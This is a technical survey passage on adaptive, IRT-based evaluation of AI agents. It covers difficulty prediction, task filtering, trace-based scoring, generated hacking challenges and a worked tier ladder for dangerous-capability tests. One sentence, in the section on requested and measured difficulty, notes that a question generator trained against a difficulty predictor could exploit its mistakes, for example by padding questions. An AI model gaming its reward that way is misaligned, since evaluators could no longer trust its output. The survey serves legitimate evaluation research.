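An adaptive test wastes its first few tasks if it starts with no information about the agent's ability. Ge and colleagues avoid this by starting from θₘ + θₛ, which they estimate from other agents that used the same model or the same scaffold. They tested this on SWE-bench Verified with 30 agents whose model and scaffold had each appeared separately in the calibration data.

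They compared three procedures. The first picked tasks at random and started from a vague guess of the model's ability, with a standard deviation of 3 logits. The second started from the same guess but picked the task with the most Fisher information at each step. The third also picked tasks by information but started from the informed estimate. The error is the average distance between a procedure's ability estimate and the estimate from the full benchmark.

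Before any task was run, the informed estimate was off by an average of 0.79 logits. Random selection needed about ten tasks to match that error, and all three procedures had converged by roughly 40 tasks. The table shows the Rasch formula's predictions, assuming normally distributed errors, a perfectly matched task at every adaptive step, and an error of 0.79 after ten random tasks.

| Tasks run | Random, vague start | By information, vague start | By information, informed start |
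|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The informed start provides about as much information as four well-matched tasks, so its advantage fades quickly, as it did in the experiment. By this calculation, random selection should still have had about 1.7 times the error of the adaptive procedures at 40 tasks, but in the experiment it had caught up by then. Real tasks probably provide less information than the formula predicts, because some discriminate poorly and the estimated difficulties contain errors.

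Skipping ten SWE-bench Verified tasks saves at most about $10, since each task costs $0.70 to $1. If each task cost $85, as a full run on one of AISI's cyber ranges does, skipping ten would save $850. But AISI has only a few ranges, whereas the adaptive procedures chose from 500 calibrated tasks.

The informed start isn't available for a newly trained model, because the method has no θₘ for a model it has never seen. Ge and colleagues excluded agents built on such models. The method is better suited to checking whether a model already assigned to a tier still belongs there when someone combines it with a scaffold known from other models. A few tasks could then show whether the combination needs a full test.

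### Predicting a task's difficulty

BRIDGE could not place tasks that no model had solved. Ge and colleagues offer a partial way around this by predicting difficulty from the task itself. Claude Opus 4.6 rates each task on features such as how much specialist knowledge it needs, how complex the solution is and how hard the result is to verify. Another model explores the code and rates features such as its size. A linear formula then converts 15 ratings into a difficulty:

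b = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₅f₁₅ + constant

The f values are the ratings. Ge and colleagues choose the weights, w, to match the difficulties of tasks that agents have already attempted, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

The measure of success is AUC, the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen pass a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every pass above every failure scores 1. The baseline predicts from each agent's average pass rate alone, so it treats all tasks as equally hard.

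| Benchmark | Agent's average only | Ratings from the task description | Ratings with tests, solution and code | Difficulty fitted to all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| GSO | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

SWE-bench Pro contains harder GitHub problems, and GSO tests whether agents can make programs run almost as fast as an expert's version. The task description provides about half of the improvement over the baseline on SWE-bench Verified, but on its own it did not help on GSO, where most of the gain came from the reference solution. This limits the savings on expert-built tasks, because most of the building cost is spent by the time an expert has written the solution and tests. Before a task is built, an evaluator has only the description to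 judge whether it would fill a gap between tiers.

Predictions for a new benchmark were weaker. When Ge and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and predicted the fourth, the best version scored 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro (baseline 0.57) and 0.74 on GSO (baseline 0.64). GSO's tasks are on average about 2.5 logits harder than those of SWE-bench Pro and 3.8 logits harder than those of SWE-bench Verified. The GSO result therefore shows that the method can partly sort tasks harder than most of those it was trained on.

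The measure depends only on the order of the predictions, so it doesn't show that the method can place tasks on the scale. If every predicted difficulty were 3 logits too low, the score would be the same, but an agent with a predicted pass rate of 90% would really have one of 31%, and the evaluator would put the whole set of tasks in the wrong tier. Ge and colleagues call predictions for a new benchmark a coarse first estimate. These predictions could help an evaluator decide which of several unsolved tasks to try first, but setting a cut score requires better evidence.

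### The 30–70% filter

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes a much simpler method, which is to run new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of past agents passed. This requires only a table of past results, with no fitted abilities or adaptive software.

Ndzomga kept tasks with pass rates of 30% to 70% because they provide the most Fisher information. For a Rasch item, this is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of passing. It peaks at 0.25 when P is 50% and is still 0.21 at 30% or 70%, but only 0.05 at 5% or 95%. Dropping the extremes therefore removes many tasks but little information. Tasks with pass rates of about 15% or 85% still provide half the maximum information, but Ndzomga chose the narrower range to cut the number of tasks roughly in half.

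But P in the formula is the new agent's chance of passing, while the filter uses the average over past agents. These are similar only if the new agent is about as able as a typical past one.

Ndzomga tested the filter on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents under the same conditions. The median cost of running one agent on those seven benchmarks is roughly $800. The last two columns below show how closely the reduced sets reproduced the full ranking, averaged over several ways of holding out agents. The random sets had the same number of tasks as the filtered sets.

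| Benchmark | Agents | Tasks | Tasks kept | Rank correlation, filter | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 101 | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 32 | 165 | 82 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified, small version | 28 | 50 | 21 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 13 | 307 | 93 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 26 | 50 | 28 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
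| CoreBench Hard (reproducing research) | 38 | 45 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 22 | 300 | 95 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 24 | 65 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

The filter removed 44–70% of the tasks on every benchmark except SciCode. On the first four benchmarks, however, random selection did nearly as well, so most of the saving there comes simply from running fewer tasks, as it did with short safety prompts. The filter helps more on the other benchmarks. It also avoids unlucky random draws, such as one on Online Mind2Web that had a correlation of only 0.54.

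The filter preserves rankings better than scores. When Ndzomga held out every agent that used a particular scaffold, the rank correlation was still 0.92 with the best selection method for each benchmark, but the predictions explained only 65% of the variance in scores. A new scaffold may raise all the scores or spread them further apart without changing their order. If three agents score 20%, 40% and 60% on the reduced set and 35%, 45% and 55% on the full one, the ranking is correct but the scores are off by 15, 5 and 5 points.

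A ranking is enough for a leaderboard, but a tier decision depends on which side of a cut score an agent falls. A ranking can also be enough for a tier decision if the evaluator already knows that another agent is just above the cut score, because any agent that ranks higher is above it too. But if the new agent ranks first, the ranking doesn't show how far ahead it is, which an evaluator watching for the next tier needs to know.

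### The hard tasks that the filter removes

Suppose a new agent is 3 logits more able than a typical past agent. It has a 95% chance of passing a task that half of the past agents passed, so the task provides only 0.045 units of information. Forty such tasks would leave a standard error of 0.74 logits. Eight tasks whose difficulty matched the new agent's ability would leave a slightly smaller standard error of 0.71 logits, but the filter has removed those tasks because a typical past agent would have passed them only 5% of the time.

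In Ndzomga's experiments, sets made up of the hardest tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.91 for the filter, and he concludes that the hardest tasks add mostly noise. That is correct for ranking past agents, because a task that nearly all of them fail cannot separate them. But the same task becomes informative when a new agent has an even chance of solving it. An evaluator who had removed such tasks would see the new agent pass almost everything and could not measure the limit of its ability.

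Early-warning tests also tend to have skewed difficulties, which leave the filter with too few tasks. SciCode had only four tasks in the middle range because agents failed most of the others. A set of hacking tasks built for a tier that no model has reached should be similarly skewed. If fewer than 10% of tasks fall within the range, Ndzomga recommends widening it to 25–75% and then to 15–85%, but even the widest range excludes tasks that no agent has passed.

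Ndzomga tested the filter on newer agents. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gained 51 agents in the three and a half months after its launch, with 17 new kinds of scaffold. Ndzomga chose the tasks using only earlier agents and predicted each new agent's performance in turn, with a rank correlation of 0.975. This is encouraging for ordinary progress, but it averages over all the new agents, many of which probably weren't stronger than the best earlier ones. Ndzomga warns that a large jump in capability could make previously impossible tasks routine, and recommends a full run when such a jump occurs.

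The filter could still serve as the first stage of a longer test. An evaluator would run the hard tasks only when an agent passes, say, 85% of the middle range. This would save money on weak agents but little on strong ones. An adaptive test would move to harder tasks without a separate rule, but it needs difficulty estimates for them.

### Evidence from how an agent worked

An agent's long attempt at a task provides very little evidence if only the pass or failure is recorded. The agent also leaves a trace, a record of the files it opened, the commands it ran and the changes it made. Johnson and Helm use these traces to estimate an agent's full score from a few tasks.

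One example is a bug in Django, a web framework, that let usernames end with an invisible line break. Two agents made the same small fix. One wrote test scripts that failed because of missing settings, then checked only the changed expression. The other showed that the old code accepted a bad username and the new code rejected it, then ran 494 existing tests. The agents would get the same score if only the final code counted, but the second worked in a way that should help on harder tasks.

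To compare traces, Johnson and Helm first have a language model write a rubric for each task, with six headings such as how the agent found the relevant code and whether it checked its fix. The model then summarises each trace under those headings, and a text encoder converts the summaries to numbers that place agents close together if they worked in similar ways. A regression fitted to earlier agents with known scores then predicts the new agent's score from its position.

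The summaries are needed because, with raw traces, the method would partly be recognising familiar scaffolds. With one encoder, a simple classifier could identify the exact agent 89% of the time from a raw trace, but only 20% of the time from a summary. It could tell whether the attempt had succeeded about equally well from either (82% for raw traces and 84% for summaries).

The tests covered 107 agents on SWE-bench Verified and 65 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Johnson and Helm predicted each agent's score without using data from other agents built on the same family of models. The table gives the average error on SWE-bench Verified in percentage points. For comparison, guessing the average score of the other agents gave an error of 13.9 points.

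| Tasks run | Passes and failures only | Traces only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, random | 12.7 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 1, adaptive | 8.0 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| 5, random | 8.8 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| 5, adaptive | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| 20, random | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 20, adaptive | 3.4 | 6.0 | 3.4 |

Traces help most when the agent has attempted only a few tasks. After 20 adaptively chosen tasks, they no longer reduce the error on SWE-bench Verified, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0 they reduce it only from 3.9 to 3.7 points.

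Johnson and Helm estimate that traces cut the cost of getting the error below 10 points on SWE-bench Verified from $10 to $2, assuming each task costs $2. This estimate assumes tasks are chosen at random. With adaptive selection, one task brings the error down to 8 points without traces, so traces would save nothing at the 10-point threshold for an evaluator with a calibrated task bank. The estimate also treats the cost of writing rubrics and summaries as negligible.

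For dangerous-capability tests, a more relevant saving may be in grading. The trace-only prediction doesn't require grading the new agent's runs, so it could work on tasks that only an expert can grade. The evaluator would still need graded results from many earlier agents. With 20 earlier agents instead of 107, the error after five random tasks on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.9 to 8.6 points.

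The method assumes that agents that work in similar ways get similar scores. This is plausible within the tested range, where scores on SWE-bench Verified ran from 10% to 79%. A much stronger agent might skip steps that weaker agents need, and its short trace could resemble that of an agent that stopped checking its work. Leaving a model family out of the calibration data tests whether the method works for an unfamiliar developer's agents, but not whether it works for much stronger agents, because other families of similar strength remain in the data.

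Evaluators would also need access to complete traces. One provider banned Johnson and Helm's account because their large-scale summarising looked like an attempt to copy a model's reasoning. Traces from weapons or hacking tasks would be even harder to share, since the trace of a successful attempt may contain working instructions for an attack. A table of passes and failures is much safer to share.

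### Using the traces of past agents

*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents PTA-IRT, a method that summarises traces, mainly from past agents, and uses them to improve the estimates of each task's difficulty and discrimination. It then picks a fixed subset of tasks for every new agent and estimates the agent's ability mainly from its passes and failures on that subset.

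The statistical model has four parameters for each task:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The floor, c, allows for lucky passes, as in FUSE. The ceiling, d, allows for tasks that even a very able agent sometimes fails, for example because of faulty automatic tests. During training, a summary can shift a and b for a given attempt, so a pass after a confused search can count differently from a direct one. A "teacher" version of the model uses the summaries and trains a "student" version that predicts results without them.

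Duan and colleagues ran 10% of the tasks in each of four versions of SWE-bench and compared PTA-IRT with seven earlier methods based on item response theory. They trained on three quarters of the agents at a time and tested on the rest. The last column below gives the largest average error to expect from running the same number of randomly chosen tasks and reporting the percentage passed. That column is a calculation, not one of their results.

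| Version of SWE-bench | Agents | Tasks run | Error, PTA-IRT | Error, best earlier method | Expected error, plain percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 35 | 30 | 4.5 points | 11.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Verified | 70 | 50 | 4.3 points | 13.0 points | 5.4 points |
| Full | 14 | 229 | 4.8 points | 7.3 points | 2.5 points |
| Pro | 14 | 73 | 2.9 points | 7.3 points | 4.4 points |

PTA-IRT beats all the earlier methods by a wide margin, but the plain percentage would too, and on the full benchmark it should have only about half of PTA-IRT's error. Training data from 10 or 11 agents is far too little to estimate four parameters well for each of 2,294 tasks, so the statistical model can add more error than it removes.

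There is also very little evidence behind the ranking results for the two smallest panels. On the full benchmark, PTA-IRT had a Kendall correlation of 0.956, compared with 0.934 for the best earlier methods. This measure is based on how many pairs of agents are ordered correctly. With 14 agents there are 91 pairs, so PTA-IRT put two pairs in the wrong order, compared with three for the best earlier methods.

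Spreading tasks across difficulty levels matters more to PTA-IRT's accuracy than using traces, though Duan and colleagues credit the traces for the improvement. The method divides tasks into difficulty bands and picks the most informative ones within each. When the researchers instead picked the most informative tasks overall, the average error rose from 4.1 to 17.6 points. It rose to only 5.4 points when they chose tasks without the traces, and to 6.8 when they dropped the teacher. Traces do seem to help, but an evaluator who lacks them can get much of the benefit by covering the full range of difficulty. Unlike the 30–70% filter, this also keeps some hard tasks in the test.

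### Agents above the calibrated range

A starting guess based on past agents can make the test underestimate an unusually strong one. Suppose past agents have abilities with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the test starts from these values. A new agent that passes five tasks of difficulty 0 gets an estimate of about 1.2, whether its true ability is 3 or 6. With a standard deviation of 3, the same five passes give an estimate of 2.7. A narrow starting guess reduces the number of tasks needed for a typical agent, but a wider one is safer for a newly trained model, though it makes the test longer.

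Public leaderboards already contain the data for a better test of these methods. An evaluator could calibrate on the lower-scoring two thirds of agents and then estimate the abilities of the strongest third. Duan and colleagues split agents at random, which usually leaves some agents in the calibration data that are as strong as those being tested. For short science questions, Li and colleagues found that the error rose by half when they calibrated on older models and tested on newer ones, and a split by strength would be even harder than a split by age.

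Better scaffolds could also extend the calibrated range before a stronger model exists. If model and scaffold abilities add, as Ge and colleagues assume, replacing Terminus 2 with ForgeCode would raise a model's chance of solving a task 3 logits above its level from about 5% to 15%. Running today's best model with several strong scaffolds would therefore produce more successes on the hardest tasks, which would improve the estimates of their difficulty. The extra runs cost money but don't require experts to build anything new.

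## Items generated to a chosen difficulty

Adaptive tests reduce the number of items each model has to answer, but someone still has to write the items. In automatic item generation, which John Bormuth first described in the 1960s, a test specialist prepares a template, called an item model, and a program fills it in to produce a family of items. The program can produce items of a chosen difficulty by varying features that affect difficulty, such as the number of rules behind a pattern puzzle. It can also produce fresh copies of an item that may have leaked by changing surface details that should not affect difficulty, such as the names in a word problem. Automatic generation works well for some narrow kinds of item. When 169 people took 25 generated pattern puzzles, their answers fitted the Rasch formula well, and the rules behind each puzzle explained how hard it was.

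### Difficulty predicted from the text

A template covers only one kind of question. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used language models instead, so that one method could cover many subjects. The data came from HELM, Stanford University's framework for running many benchmarks in the same way, and included answers from 172 models to 217,268 questions in 22 datasets, with 32 to 135 models per dataset.

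Amortised calibration uses existing answers to learn how difficulty depends on a question's text, so that each new question does not have to be run on dozens of models. A language model, Llama 3 8B, turns each question and a short description of its dataset into 4,096 numbers. A weighted sum of these numbers, like the one Ge and colleagues applied to their 15 ratings, gives the difficulty. Truong and colleagues chose the weights that made the recorded passes and failures most probable under the Rasch formula.

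The predicted difficulties worked about as well as ordinary calibration for questions left out of the fit, both for predicting passes and for estimating models' abilities. With ordinary calibration, the Rasch formula had an AUC of 0.83 on held-out answers. But an ability estimate pools many questions, so large errors on single questions can cancel out. Ge and colleagues' predictions for coding tasks worked much less well than difficulties fitted to results, so the method may work best for short questions like those it was trained on.

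### Requested and measured difficulty

Truong and colleagues then trained a second language model to write questions. It receives a description of a dataset and a requested difficulty. They first trained it on existing questions, then used reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = −|predicted difficulty − requested difficulty|

For each request, the generator writes 64 candidate items, and the program keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the requested difficulty. The average gap between the two was 0.12 logits on the training set and 0.15 on the test set. Without reinforcement learning and selection among candidates, the gap was about ten times as large.

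These figures compare the requested difficulty with a predicted difficulty. Measuring a question's actual difficulty requires running it on models. The generator could also learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. For example, if long questions happened to be harder in the original data, the generator could pad an easy question to raise its predicted difficulty.

Random errors in difficulty do less harm than a consistent bias. If true difficulties scatter around the requested difficulty with a standard deviation of 1 logit, an adaptive test loses only about a sixth of its information. But if every generated question is 1 logit easier than predicted, the test overestimates every model's ability by 1 logit, and adding more questions from the same generator will not correct this.

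Truong and colleagues also gave 35 real models two sets of 1,000 questions generated in the style of AIR-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They held eight of the models out of the calibration. For those eight, ability estimates from the generated questions correlated at about 0.81 with estimates from the original questions, though with so few models the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.96. The result suggests that the generated questions measure something similar to the originals, but a question requested at difficulty 2 could still have a difficulty of 1 or 3.

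Questions for AIR-Bench are also easy to generate because a model passes by refusing, so they don't need an answer key. A generated chemistry question needs one, and if the key is wrong, good models will fail the question and it will look hard. Truong and colleagues call human experts essential for reviewing generated questions.

Truong and colleagues report a reduction in the number of questions run, not the number written. They simulated 200 test-takers and compared adaptive with random question selection. To reach a reliability of 95%, meaning that error accounts for 5% of the variance in estimated abilities, the adaptive test needed 53% fewer questions on average and up to 86% fewer. On AIR-Bench, 31 questions from a bank of 5,236 were enough, but the same number from a much smaller bank was not. They take this as a reason to generate more questions.

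The figure of 31 is hard to reconcile with the Rasch formula. Even if every item matched the test-taker's ability perfectly, 31 items would leave a standard error of 0.36 logits. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1, as in the simulation, the reliability would be about 89%. The advantage of a large bank is plausible, but the exact saving is doubtful.

HELM now includes the adaptive test. It selects from existing questions in the 22 datasets, using difficulties calibrated in advance, as Truong and colleagues explain in a blog post of the same title.

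### New items when the bank runs out

A bank needs new items most when a model is too strong for the old ones. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, by Haoxiang Wang, Da Yu and Huishuai Zhang, describes Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a method that generates items only in such cases. It has separate Rasch scales for four behaviours: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, following detailed instructions, and resisting pressure to agree with a false claim.

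For each scale, Wang, Yu and Zhang generated 500 items and ran each one 40 times on each of nine open models. They kept the items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 183 to 416 anchors per scale. Leaving one model out of the calibration typically moved an item's difficulty by about 0.1 logits, and it never moved the omitted model's own ability by more than 0.08. But the difficulties moved 2.5 to 3.6 times as far as the fitted formula predicts from chance alone. Forty runs per model make each pass rate precise, but there are only nine models, and some items evidently suit particular ones.

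A new model first takes an adaptive test made of anchors. If its estimated ability falls outside the range of the nine reference models, a search begins for items that the new model passes about half the time. Each candidate item combines a simple request with added features that make it harder, such as a limit on the length of the answer. The search tends to add more of these features if the model nearly always passes, and fewer if it nearly always fails. It also more often reuses requests and features that have produced pass rates near 50%.

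The new items still have no place on the scale. A pass rate of 50% shows that an item's difficulty equals the new model's ability, but that ability is the unknown quantity. Wang, Yu and Zhang therefore run each new item on the nine reference models as well, and hold their abilities fixed at the old values. The item's difficulty is the value of b at which the expected number of passes equals the observed number:

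k₁ + k₂ + … + k₉ = 40 × (P₁ + P₂ + … + P₉)

Here kⱼ is the number of passes by reference model j in its 40 runs, and Pⱼ is its pass rate under the Rasch formula, which depends on b.

For example, suppose there are only three reference models, with abilities of −1, 0 and 1. If they pass an item 17 times in 120 runs, its difficulty is about 2, because their expected pass rates at that difficulty are 5%, 12% and 27%. A new model that passes half its runs on this item has an ability of about 2. The anchors' difficulties stay fixed too, so the new model's result can be compared with all earlier ones.

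### How well the extension worked

Wang, Yu and Zhang first tested the search on the nine reference models, seeking 50 items for each. Stronger models received harder items, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 between a model's ability and the average difficulty of its items. The correlations were still 0.82 to 0.97 when they excluded each model's answers to the items found for it.

The search gave misleading results for one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It found harmful requests that the model refused about half the time, although the fitted scale predicted a refusal rate of 83%. Those requests reflect a peculiarity of the model more than its general tendency to refuse. A search for tasks of intermediate difficulty in a dangerous skill could likewise collect tasks that happen to suit or confuse one model.

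The researchers then tested five models from families outside the reference panel. Seven of the 20 model-scale combinations fell outside the panel's range, and the researchers report the extension for six of those seven. The table gives ability estimates from the short adaptive test and from the full set of anchors, before and after adding about 50 new items.

| Scale and model | Short test, before | All anchors, before | Short test, after | All anchors, after |
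|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests, Falcon-H1R-7B | 4.91 | 3.60 | 3.12 | 3.28 |
| Refusing harmful requests, phi-4 | 2.76 | 2.19 | 2.80 | 2.26 |
| Refusing harmful requests, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 2.11 | 1.78 | 2.01 | 1.79 |
| Answering harmless requests, Falcon-H1R-7B | −1.81 | −2.20 | −2.34 | −2.22 |
| Following instructions, Falcon-H1R-7B | 1.28 | 1.38 | 1.99 | 1.76 |
| Resisting pressure, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1.78 | 3.13 | 2.35 | 2.96 |

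The average gap between the short test and the full set fell from 0.68 logits to 0.31. For phi-4 it hardly changed, and for Falcon on instructions it grew. The reported standard errors after the extension are 0.02 to 0.05 logits, far smaller than most of the remaining gaps, because they are calculated as if the items' difficulties were known exactly.

The method can work for items somewhat above the reference models' ability because models can attempt a short item many times. A model with an ability of 1 passes an item of difficulty 3.6 about 7% of the time, or roughly three times in 40 runs. At difficulty 7, it would probably fail all 40, and the evaluator would again have a task that no reference model solves.

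Long agent tasks lack even this advantage. METR's repeated runs of the same task mostly gave the same result, so a weak model that fails a long task once may well fail it 40 times. A full run on one of AISI's cyber ranges costs $85, and at that price 40 runs on each of nine models would cost $30,600 for a single item.

### Generated tasks for agents

Several groups now generate whole tasks for agents, including the software the agent works in. The simplest way to control a task's difficulty is to change its size or structure. *Anchor* (2026) describes 300 generated business-software tasks, such as planning production and purchases. Tasks with more orders and constraints were harder for every model tested.

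*Agentick* (2026) tests agents on 37 kinds of generated task at four difficulty levels. Average success fell from 55% on the easy level to 33% on medium, 22% on hard and 17% on expert. The levels are in the right order but unevenly spaced. In log odds, the steps between them are about 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 logits, so the expert level is only slightly harder than the hard one. If an evaluator had used these levels as tier borders, the second-highest tier, between hard and expert, would have been very narrow.

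Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *EvoProbe*, had eight models write hacking challenges based on examples from Cybench. Each challenge came with target software, a scoring script and a reference solution. The researchers then checked the candidates in three stages:

1. A program started the target and ran the reference solution to confirm that the scoring worked.
2. They removed every challenge on which one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, got a full score.
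3. AI agents looked for faults and unintended shortcuts, and human reviewers checked the findings and decided what to keep.

They kept 66 of the 169 candidates, one for each combination of author model, category and round, so the ratio doesn't show how many were sound. The second check is a crude measure of difficulty because, as *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) points out, a single model's errors reflect both an item's difficulty and the model's own weaknesses.

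For the second round, Guo and colleagues chose the three models that had written the hardest challenges and gave them a summary of where models had succeeded and failed in the first round. The eight models averaged 3.59 out of 10 on the 18 new challenges, down from 4.07 on the first 18 written by the same three models, and every model scored lower. These declines are weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be, because all eight models took the same challenges and two or three very hard ones could have lowered every score.

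The choice of author model affected difficulty more than the feedback did. In the first round, other models averaged 3.2 to 4.2 on challenges written by the three chosen models, and at least 6.4 on those written by the other five. Guo and colleagues can therefore make challenges harder, but they cannot request a particular difficulty.

Their results do show that a model can write tasks it cannot reliably solve. GPT-5.6-Terra, the strongest of the eight, averaged 5.87 out of 10 on the first 18 challenges, which it had written with two other OpenAI models. Hiding a flaw is often easier than finding one. This makes generating tasks more promising for hacking than for laboratory work, where a script cannot test a solution.

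### What an expert still has to check

Before a generated task can help decide a tier, someone has to confirm that its scoring is valid, that it can be solved, and that solving it is relevant to the threat. The first two checks can take little work when the task is short. In *RoboWits* (2026), three people tried 60 generated robot tasks by remote control, with two minutes per attempt. They solved all 60 and agreed with 88% of the assigned difficulty scores.

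Other projects use agents for these checks. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) has several different agents attempt each generated task and counts a success as evidence that the task is solvable. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) starts from a sequence of actions that solves the task, makes the task harder without changing that sequence, and has an agent attempt it again with partial hints. If the harder version fails the check, the program tries a simpler one.

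Both methods work best for task difficulties within the range of current agents' abilities. Early-warning tests need tasks that every agent fails, but an evaluator can't tell whether such a task is very hard or broken.

Selecting the hardest generated tasks also raises the share that are broken. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 tasks, of which 50 are broken and 20 are sound but too hard for every current model. Agents solve the other 930. Of the 70 unsolved tasks, 71% are broken, so an expert has to review 3.5 tasks for each one she can use. If a review takes a quarter as long as building a task from scratch, this process saves only about an eighth of her time. If automatic checks reduce the broken tasks from 50 to 10, the saving rises to about 60%. Better checks therefore help more than a generator that writes more tasks.

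A quarter may be optimistic for some tasks. Unlike the scientists behind TroubleshootingBench, an expert reviewing a generated protocol has not used it in person. She can judge whether the planted mistake would plausibly cause the stated failure, but may need an experiment to be sure. An attack as long as the one in AISI's The Last Ones is also slow to verify by hand. Guo and colleagues list human review among the costs of their method, even though their tasks are much smaller, limited to 20 minutes and 30 steps per run.

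There is no automatic check for relevance. A model that learns from contest puzzles will tend to write more of them, and these can be valid, solvable and well spaced in difficulty without representing what a real attacker has to do. An expert in the threat has to judge relevance, ideally before anyone pays to calibrate the tasks.

### Many versions of one checked task

An evaluator can also use one expert review for a whole family of tasks, much as human testers do with a template. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, started from 16 existing hacking challenges. A program rewrote each challenge's code without changing its behaviour or its flaw, producing 24 versions of each, including the original. It then ran the reference solution on every version to confirm that it was still solvable.

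The researchers tested 13 model configurations, with five runs per version. Adding one kind of redundant code, such as loops or functions that never run, left success at 89–95%. Combining several kinds lowered it to 64%, and disguising the combined code with a separate tool lowered it further to 25%. These figures span about 4 logits if each is treated as the pass rate on a single Rasch item. All the versions came from challenges that experts had already built.

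The automatic check depends on the quality of the reference solution. Honarvar and colleagues had to drop some challenges because their solutions contained bugs or could not run as programs. They also chose challenges that models could already solve, since they would have learned little from making an unsolved one more confusing.

A harder version of a challenge requires a model to read more confusing code, but the flaw and the way to exploit it stay the same. Honarvar and colleagues stress that the versions do not test new hacking skills. A model that passes the hardest version of a simple challenge may still fail to find a subtler flaw, so these versions can't replace tasks from a higher tier.

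Twenty-four versions of one challenge should not count as 24 tasks, because their results are likely to be correlated, as those of repeated runs are. The versions are mainly useful for replacing a challenge that has leaked and for showing whether a model solved the original by understanding it or by recognising it from training. For both purposes, the evaluator should calibrate the new version separately, because even renaming variables lowered success on some versions by several percentage points.

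## A worked ladder: how many tasks a tier decision needs

The example in this section applies the Rasch formula to invented tiers, tasks and models to estimate roughly how many tasks an evaluator must build to place a model in a tier. None of the cases so far shows this, because none has a full set of tiers with well-calibrated tasks in each.

Suppose an evaluator divides hacking ability into five tiers, with eight tasks in each. Tasks within a tier have the same difficulty, and the difficulties of the five tiers are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 logits. A model reaches a tier when it would pass half of that tier's tasks, so each tier's cut score equals the difficulty of its tasks. Tier 3, for example, runs from 0 to 2, where tier 4 begins. For simplicity, the example assumes that the evaluator knows every difficulty exactly and that the tasks are independent. Real ladders, such as AISI's four levels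 of cyber task, meet neither condition.

### Tier width and standard error

Take a model with an ability of 0, which only just reaches tier 3. A task contributes P(1 − P) to the total information, so the 40 tasks together give

8 × (0.0177 + 0.1050 + 0.2500 + 0.1050 + 0.0177) = 3.96

and the standard error is 1/√3.96 = 0.50 logits. The easiest and hardest tiers contribute very little. Without them, the remaining 24 tasks give 3.68 units of information and a standard error of 0.52. The evaluator saves 40% of the runs and loses almost no precision.

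She still has to build all 40 tasks. A later model with an ability of 2 would need the tasks at 4 that this one skipped, and she couldn't have known which 24 to choose without some idea of the model's ability.

The next table gives standard errors for models at other abilities. The half-size ladder has four tasks per tier instead of eight.

| Model's ability | All 40 tasks | 24 tasks in the three nearest tiers | Half-size ladder, 20 tasks |
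|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (border of tier 3) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 1 (middle of tier 3) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 4 (border of tier 5) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 6 (above all the tasks) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

The easiest model to classify is one in the middle of a tier, 1 logit from either border. With 40 tasks, its 95% interval is about ±1 logit and just fits inside the tier. With 20 tasks, the interval is ±1.4 logits and extends into both neighbouring tiers, so the model's tier remains undecided.

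At an ability of 6, the model is 2 logits above the hardest tasks, and the standard error doubles to 1. That figure understates the uncertainty, because the model has a 31% chance of passing all 40 tasks, which would leave it with no finite ability estimate. Adding eight tasks at difficulty 6 would lower the standard error to 0.58, whereas doubling the ladder to 80 tasks, with eight more at each of the five existing difficulties, would lower it only to 0.71.

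The Rasch formula also gives the number of tasks needed for other tier widths. P(1 − P) is the slope of the pass rate, which rises from 0 to 1, so the area under P(1 − P) is exactly 1. If tasks are spread evenly along the scale, the total information therefore roughly equals the number of tasks per logit. The ladder has four tasks per logit, which gives 4 units of information and the standard error of 0.50 found above.

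For a mid-tier model's 95% interval to fit inside a tier of width w, 1.96 standard errors must be no more than w/2. With d tasks per logit, this means

d = 15.4 / w²

| Tier width (logits) | Tasks per logit | Tasks per tier | Tasks to cover 10 logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 38 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 154 |
| 0.5 | 61 | 31 | 615 |

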